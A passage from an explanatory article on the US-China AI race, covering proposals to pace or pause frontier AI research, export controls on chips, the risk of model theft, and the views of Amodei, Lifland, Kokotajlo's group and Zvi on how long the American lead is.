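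Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year, Al Jazeera reported. A year would be quick for diplomacy, but X needs only 8 months for both steps.

### Keeping the lead instead

Anthropic has also argued for staying ahead of China. In its paper on two scenarios for 2028, it writes that democracies must lead in AI, already have a large advantage in compute, and mainly need to avoid squandering it by making it easier for China to catch up. Amodei's plan would likewise seek China's cooperation on safety while keeping the export controls on chips.

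This makes some sense for X, because the fewer chips Y has, the more X can slow down without Y's agreement. But Y gets little from an agreement that keeps it behind permanently, and the Global Times has already described pacing in those terms. The controls may also give Y more reason to steal X's AI.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slower American progress would slow China too, because American companies would have less capable models. This argument applies to a follower that distils the leader's models or steals each new one, but much less to Y, which already has an AI that can do research.

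The main difficulty is that the lead is short. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers use it for alignment. But by Amodei's account, American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so even giving up the whole lead would gain a year at most. Lifland believes many years are necessary, and would stop AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. If China still kept racing, Lifland would resume research as slowly as possible without losing.

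*AI 2040: Plan A*, from Kokotajlo's group, proposes a deal in which the two countries pause frontier research for a couple of years. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* says the plan reads a bit like a fairy tale because there is little sign of leaders brave enough to adopt it. Zvi is more relaxed about China and thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does, especially when it comes to China's ability to advance the frontier by itself. Stealing an AI that can nearly automate AI research would make it considerably easier for China to do that.
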